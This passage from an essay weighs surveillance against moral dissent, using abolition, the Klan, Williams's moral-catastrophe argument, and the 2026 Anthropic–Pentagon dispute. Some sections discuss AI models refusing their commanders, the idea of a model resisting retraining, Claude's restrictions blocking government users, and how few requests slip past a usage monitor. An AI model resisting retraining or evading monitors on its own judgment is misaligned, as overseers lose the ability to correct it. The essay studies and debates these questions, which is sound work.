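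Much of the British campaign against slavery took place in public. Buchanan and Powell describe how abolitionists paid for speaking tours by freed slaves and supplied clergymen with ready-made sermons. But to gather some of their evidence, the abolitionists sent artists onto slave ships under false pretences to draw the conditions below deck. Under near-total surveillance, recordings from the ships would already exist, and the campaigners would need permission to show them.

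Records of private behaviour can help a defendant, as they did in a court case in Provo, Utah, around 2000. According to Ben Wizner, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, prosecutors charged the owner of an adult video shop with obscenity, which partly depends on the standards of the local community. The defence collected figures from hotels and cable companies showing that people in Provo, a conservative Mormon city, watched more pornography than the national average. The jury soon acquitted him. Wizner nevertheless opposes perfect enforcement because he thinks social change often depends on people breaking rules in private, and the Provo defence itself relied on residents having watched pornography.

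**Private thought** would survive in any of the four arrangements unless the authority could read minds or control what people learned. But people thinking alone make mistakes they don't notice. Condorcet had more time and education than almost anyone, and still found reasons to keep other people enslaved for decades. Anderson points out that we often regret even carefully considered decisions about our own lives. Private thought also can't change laws until somebody says it aloud.

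John Newton's life gives some reason to doubt that the commanders would reconsider their values without an outside movement. Newton, who later wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", was a devout Christian while he captained slave ships, and he had no moral scruples about the work. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he looked back on it in horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to seriously challenge the trade.

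Rulers have sometimes acted sooner. Tsar Alexander II freed Russia's serfs by decree in 1861, but he had recently lost the Crimean War and had told his nobles that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below. The former serfs then had to pay for their land in instalments scheduled over 49 years. Commanders who had no reason to fear revolt or defeat would not face the pressure that moved Alexander, and even if they did reform, they might set terms that favoured themselves, as he did. They might still care about their honour, which Tam thinks was enough to move many Britons.

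An obedient superintelligence could also produce moral arguments, and might have made Ruth's case before she was born. It could show its commanders where their principles contradicted one another, but they would have to ask for this, and they would decide who else could read the answer. They could also ask for the best possible defence of the existing law. Public agreement would be weak evidence that Ruth's view was true, since people might accept it because the machine argued well for it.

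Simulation might replace some experiments. Patheos' *Learning by Perturbation*, a reply to Marlinspike, suggests that people can, as a last resort, question a taboo by reading fiction about life without it. A superintelligence could go further and simulate thousands of families living by Ruth's rules for decades.

Anderson's doubts about thought experiments also apply to a simulation. She thinks people judge imaginary cases less seriously than real ones, and often misjudge even the real ones. A simulation would also have to assume how children change when they grow up in several households, which is what the experiment was supposed to discover. Making the artificial children more realistic would help, but if they became realistic enough to suffer, the simulation would itself be an experiment on children.

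### The case for closing the gaps

The gaps in surveillance that protected abolitionists and gay men have also protected murderers. Confederate veterans founded the Ku Klux Klan in Pulaski, Tennessee, soon after the American Civil War. Its members swore secrecy, wore disguises and rode at night. They whipped and killed Black voters and their white allies. Victims often could not identify their attackers, and witnesses were afraid to testify.

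Congress passed the Ku Klux Klan Act in 1871. That October, President Grant suspended habeas corpus (the right to challenge imprisonment in court) in nine South Carolina counties, and soldiers and federal marshals arrested hundreds of suspects. The Klan had largely collapsed by the following year. If the authorities could have identified the riders the first night they rode, many of their victims would have lived.

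Better surveillance would have helped only while the government was willing to act. Later in the 1870s, the White League in Louisiana and the Red Shirts in South Carolina attacked Black voters openly, and the federal government did less and less to stop them. The case for watching violent groups is still just as strong when a government intends to protect their victims.

Reformers have often needed that protection. Lovejoy asked Alton's council for constables before a mob killed him. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent paratroopers to escort nine Black students past hostile crowds into Central High School in Little Rock, Arkansas. Ruth's families might also need the police, and officers who had heard the neighbours planning an attack could arrive before it began. A weak state with very little surveillance can leave an unpopular minority unprotected from the people around it.

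Most people who break moral rules have not discovered anything. The Patheos essay expresses doubt that people often have a useful impulse to betray a confidence or break a promise, and even Mill expected few experiments to succeed. Suppose 1,000 groups defy accepted morality and ten of them have found something better. A system that stops nine in ten groups, regardless of merit, prevents 891 mistakes and loses nine discoveries. That could easily be worthwhile if many of the mistakes would have hurt people.

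Losing new moral views does more harm if moral discoveries last longer than moral mistakes. The kibbutzim gave up communal children's houses when parents no longer wanted them, while the abolition of slavery has benefited people for generations. But harmful movements can last too. The Ku Klux Klan was revived in 1915 and had millions of members in the 1920s.

A system could do better by stopping violence and leaving peaceful dissent alone. This would catch the Klan and spare Ruth, but it would also catch David Walker, who told enslaved people to fight for their freedom. The commanders would also have to decide what counts as violence, and slaveholders thought the abolitionists' newspapers incited murder.

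In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues that every society, including ours, is probably committing some enormous wrong without knowing it. He starts with the Romans, who congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Almost every other society has had similar blind spots, though their people were often sincere, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first to have none. His argument gives a reason to value even a few moral discoveries very highly.

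His other argument uses probability. Suppose we are 95 per cent confident that our treatment of animals is not a moral catastrophe, and equally confident about prisons, world poverty and twelve other issues. If the fifteen judgments are independent, the chance that we are right about all of them is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46 per cent.

The result depends heavily on whether the possible errors are independent. If the same flaw in our thinking would make us wrong about everything or nothing, the chance of being right throughout would stay at 95 per cent. If no two of the catastrophes could be real at once, it would fall to 25 per cent. Williams thinks some of them do exclude each other, since we can't be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. He also thinks a full list would be much longer than fifteen. The argument assumes that a whole society can be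 morally mistaken. Even on that assumption, the exact figure means little, but it is hard to arrive at a low estimate of the risk.

If Williams is right, stopping moral change now would probably preserve at least one wrong on the scale of slavery. How long it lasted would depend partly on whether people rediscover suppressed ideas, as Mill thought they did. The historian Christopher Brown, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, argues that slavery existed in many civilisations but that only one, eighteenth-century Britain, produced a lasting and successful moral campaign against it. The thousands of years before it without such a campaign are worrying. The lack of a second one since then is weaker evidence that such campaigns are rare, because the first spread around the world. If some moral movements are that rare, a government that stopped one in its first year might delay the change by centuries.

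Yet Williams would consider giving up some privacy and prosperity if collecting more social and psychological data helped society find its mistakes sooner. He might prefer a closely watched country that looked for criticism and acted on it to one that protected privacy but ignored its critics.

He worries more about societies that cannot change course after they discover a mistake. In 1861 Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and ruled out any later amendment on the matter. The states never ratified it. If they had, later generations could still have defied it, as people have defied many constitutions. An obedient superintelligence with permanent orders to enforce its founders' values would be much harder to defy.

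## What could protect room for dissent?

A protection for dissenters lasts only while whoever can remove it is unwilling to do so. The parties to a contract can change it, a legislature can repeal a statute, and somebody can retrain an AI that refuses to help. Some protections limit what information an authority can collect, some limit how it can analyse the information it has, and a few limit whom it can punish.

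### Anthropic's two limits

In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep limits on surveillance in a government contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

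On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened to name it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

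Amodei had told the Pentagon that existing law was not written for what AI can do with data about Americans, and that Claude might collect more about them than its user intended. He also thought Claude was too unreliable to wage lethal warfare by itself. He did not oppose military AI, and *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) stressed how much the armed forces already relied on Claude. Anthropic described its exceptions as covering broad areas of use, and left operational decisions to the military.

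Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the military had no interest in it (Fortune, 2026), but Common Dreams quotes him as refusing to let any company "dictate the terms" of operational decisions. Officials became more worried after an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Amodei had assured the Pentagon, before it acted, that Anthropic did not object to that use. But Michael also recalled Anthropic's leaders saying that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit, which would alarm any commander.

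Patel supports Anthropic's refusal, but writes in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that he would probably have turned down the contract in Hegseth's place. He imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the military's satellite internet if he decided that Congress had not authorised a war. No army could depend on a supplier with that power. This is a good reason to change suppliers, but not to forbid every defence contractor from dealing with Anthropic, which is the step Patel condemned.

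### Two courts disagree

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She pointed out that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, to say that the two sides were "very close". Her order also found that the military limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

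A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate designation under a broader 2018 statute, which covers the risk of "any person" manipulating a product to deny its function. The judges held, two to one, that Anthropic's good intentions were irrelevant. A delivered model may stay fixed, but the military will want newer ones, which Anthropic trains. The majority added that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin's order describes one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version.

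*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority thought the president and the secretary should balance these risks. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises her view that the law concerns deliberate subversion, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

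On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as open in November. Morse (2026) says in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion stands for now. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

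A supplier that refuses to provide AI for analyzing surveillance data limits how much of it a government can analyze. Anthropic has kept its limits, which shows that the government could not simply force it to drop them. But the Pentagon could buy from other suppliers, and commanders who already controlled a superintelligence would not need a supplier.

### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February. The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected. But OpenAI said in a statement, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that the contract also protected three red lines, against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit".

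The first version of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon restricted only the use of "private information", which left the Pentagon free to use personal data bought from brokers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). After public criticism, the parties added a clause on 2 March under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The clause also covers purchased data. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) adds that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a new agreement.

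The word "intentionally" may greatly weaken the clause. Tech Policy Press asks what happens when a search of a very large dataset picks up Americans incidentally. The blogger Mike Masnick, quoted in a second Fortune article (2026), argues that a long-standing executive order already lets agencies gather Americans' messages incidentally while collecting communications abroad. The article also notes that the laws and policies the contract cites could change. Even on a generous reading, the clause does not protect dissidents in other countries.

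The contract limits both collection and analysis, but the two parties can rewrite it. One of them has also shown how it may treat a supplier that refuses to agree.

### Surveillance as a tracked risk

In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, argues that the real test will be the safeguards OpenAI builds. He thinks critics paid too much attention to the wording. AI companies already track whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Barak wants them to do the same for collecting, analysing or de-anonymising people's data on a mass scale, and for abuses such as selective prosecution. Developers would measure how well a model can do these things, build defences, and publish at least their procedures when the work is classified.

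He adds that the defences need not be perfect, because mass surveillance takes a very large number of requests. If a safeguard detects only one forbidden request in a thousand, the chance that it misses all of 10,000 requests is about 0.005 per cent (0.999^10,000). But a government that made only five requests, one for each of Mattachine's founders, would go undetected 99.5 per cent of the time.

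Someone outside the agency also has to see the alarm. The military version of Claude gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores. OpenAI's contract lets the company run its own safeguards and put its own engineers on the project, which should help as long as the Pentagon lets the engineers stay.

Barak also describes a harder problem. If AI agents replaced the staff of the tax agency, its leaders could order audits of their political enemies. Each agent might audit one person properly without knowing why that person was chosen. Human officials, he points out, go home and read the news, so they could recognize that the audits were political.

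Patel doubts that any company's safeguards will matter for long. He guesses that the best models of early 2027 could run mass surveillance if someone removed their safeguards, and that by 2028 freely downloadable models will be able to do it too, so a government could run one on its own computers. These dates are speculative, but his argument doesn't depend much on them, because open models keep improving while taking notes on a camera feed gets no harder. Tracking the risk could therefore slow this kind of analysis and give the public some warning, but it would not constrain commanders who had their own model. Patel admits he has no technical answer. He values Anthropic's refusal mainly because it helps establish a political expectation that governments should not do this.

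### Models that refuse

Developers can also train a model to refuse. A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, ruled out using them for persecution or mass surveillance. The October 2026 version is organised around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. Two of the other values, harm minimisation and human agency, seem to count against helping a government hunt dissidents.

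Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for Claude, is more explicit about power. It says that in the past, people who seized power illegitimately needed many others to cooperate. It asks Claude to refuse to help with such efforts, even if Anthropic makes the request, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether people gained it through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can check it, and whether they use it openly. However, the constitution covers Anthropic's general models, and the company says that some specialised ones don't fully fit it.

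These instructions are meant to recreate the hesitation of human enforcers. They are better suited to stopping a coup than to stopping an elected government from persecuting an unpopular minority. Eisenhower won a fair election, published his order against gay federal employees, and answered to courts and newspapers. An AI that applied the three tests in 1953 might have concluded that the order was legitimate and drawn up the list. It would have needed some further commitment to privacy or fairness to refuse.

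Many people would object that an AI able to refuse its commanders is harder to control. Patel acknowledges this difficulty, writing that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment". He still favours models with a robust sense of morality, and gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not report it as an attack. Another officer might have decided differently, but thousands of copies of one model would probably all make the same judgment, even when it was wrong. Patel also thinks a government might ban models with their own sense of right and wrong by calling them an "autonomy risk".

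Anthropic allows Claude to refuse openly but not to lie, sabotage its work or resist retraining. This makes a mistaken refusal much less dangerous, but it also lets whoever controls the training remove the refusal. A model that resisted retraining would protect dissidents better if its values were good, but could be catastrophic if they were not. Refusal can limit both analysis and punishment only if developers choose not to build an obedient superintelligence and nobody can force them to build one.

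In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. That requirement would rule out a machine seizing power for itself, but it would not limit what humans could order an AI to do. A government could meet it while using a superintelligence to track down dissenters. Burnham's proposed agreement would also cover independent checks and beneficial use, which might protect dissenters more, depending on who did the checking.

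### Laws on data and faces

Laws can stop agencies from collecting information. In April 2024 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required agencies to get a court order for personal data they currently buy, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Such limits are most useful if they come early, because later agencies can inherit existing records, as the Gestapo did with lists of gay men made by earlier police forces.

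Rules on facial recognition mostly limit how footage is analysed, while the cameras go on recording. The European Union's AI Act restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and finding suspects in serious crimes. The Act does not apply to systems used only for national security, and many governments would treat dissent as a national security matter. In 2019 San Francisco banned its police from using the technology, but The Washington Post later reported that officers there had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

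Governments can also reinterpret a law in secret. Patel recalls that the NSA justified collecting the phone records of nearly everyone in America by citing a power to obtain records "relevant" to an investigation. A secret court approved this, and the public learned of it only because Snowden leaked it, which an obedient AI workforce would not do. Legal limits could still hold if judges, legislators and investigators had enough independent power to make those who command the AI obey the law, but not if that AI had replaced the people who would enforce a judgment.

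### Encryption and narrow searches

Encryption limits what surveillance can collect. A government can't change the mathematics behind it, but can put pressure on the companies that supply it. In February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest protection for stored data from new users in Britain after the government reportedly demanded access. A government could also require every phone to run software that reads messages before they are encrypted. Encryption would delay surveillance longest if people could still build and repair their own devices, preferably with the help of an AI good enough to find the flaws that a superintelligence would exploit.

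Some cryptographers have tried to let investigators learn one fact and nothing else. In 2010 the FBI looked for two bank robbers by collecting about 150,000 phone numbers from masts near the banks and checking which appeared more than once. Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum, computer scientists then at Yale, proposed a less intrusive method in 2014. Several agencies, perhaps including a court, each hold a secret key. Each agency uses its key to scramble every number on the list from each bank. The order in which they do this doesn't affect the result, so a phone that was near three banks has the same scrambled value on all three lists. The agencies compare the lists and jointly unscramble only the matches, so nobody sees the other numbers.

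This safeguard limits analysis to a question that every agency has approved. It would have protected the privacy of nearly all the 150,000 people. But the same search that finds phones that were near three robberies can just as easily find phones that were near three meetings of a forbidden group, exposing the members even if their innocent neighbours' data stays private. Protecting the members depends on at least one keyholder being willing and able to refuse. Commanders who controlled all the keyholders, or who could take the original lists from the phone companies, could bypass the safeguard.

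### Watching the watchers

The writer David Brin thinks hiding from the powerful is hopeless. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he described two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police see the pictures, while in the other any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin preferred the second city because officials there would have to answer for what they did.

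Schneier replied in 2008 that equal access to information does not produce equal power. A police officer who sees your identity card can search databases, start a file on you or put you on a watch list. Seeing the officer's card gives you no comparable power. Schneier wanted openness for governments and privacy for citizens because both narrow the gap in power between them. Brin answered that ordinary people have never managed to stop an elite from watching them, but have sometimes held one to account.

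Watching officials can limit punishment, but only where somebody has the power to act on what the watchers find. When a teenager in Minneapolis filmed a policeman killing George Floyd in 2020, her video helped a jury in an independent court convict him of murder. The Soviet court that tried Sinyavsky and Daniel was not independent, and the transcript their wives made did not keep them out of labour camps.

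AI would probably widen the power gap between governments and citizens that worried Schneier. Patel had hoped citizens could use AI to check the government as effectively as the government could use it to monitor them, but he now expects it to multiply existing power, which favors governments because they already control the police and the army.

Brin's idea might still work on the commanders. An obedient superintelligence could keep a complete record of every order it received. If courts and opposition parties received each order immediately and could block it, the commanders would find it hard to suppress a peaceful movement quietly. They would have to accept this arrangement before they controlled the system, because afterwards they could tell it to stop sending the records.
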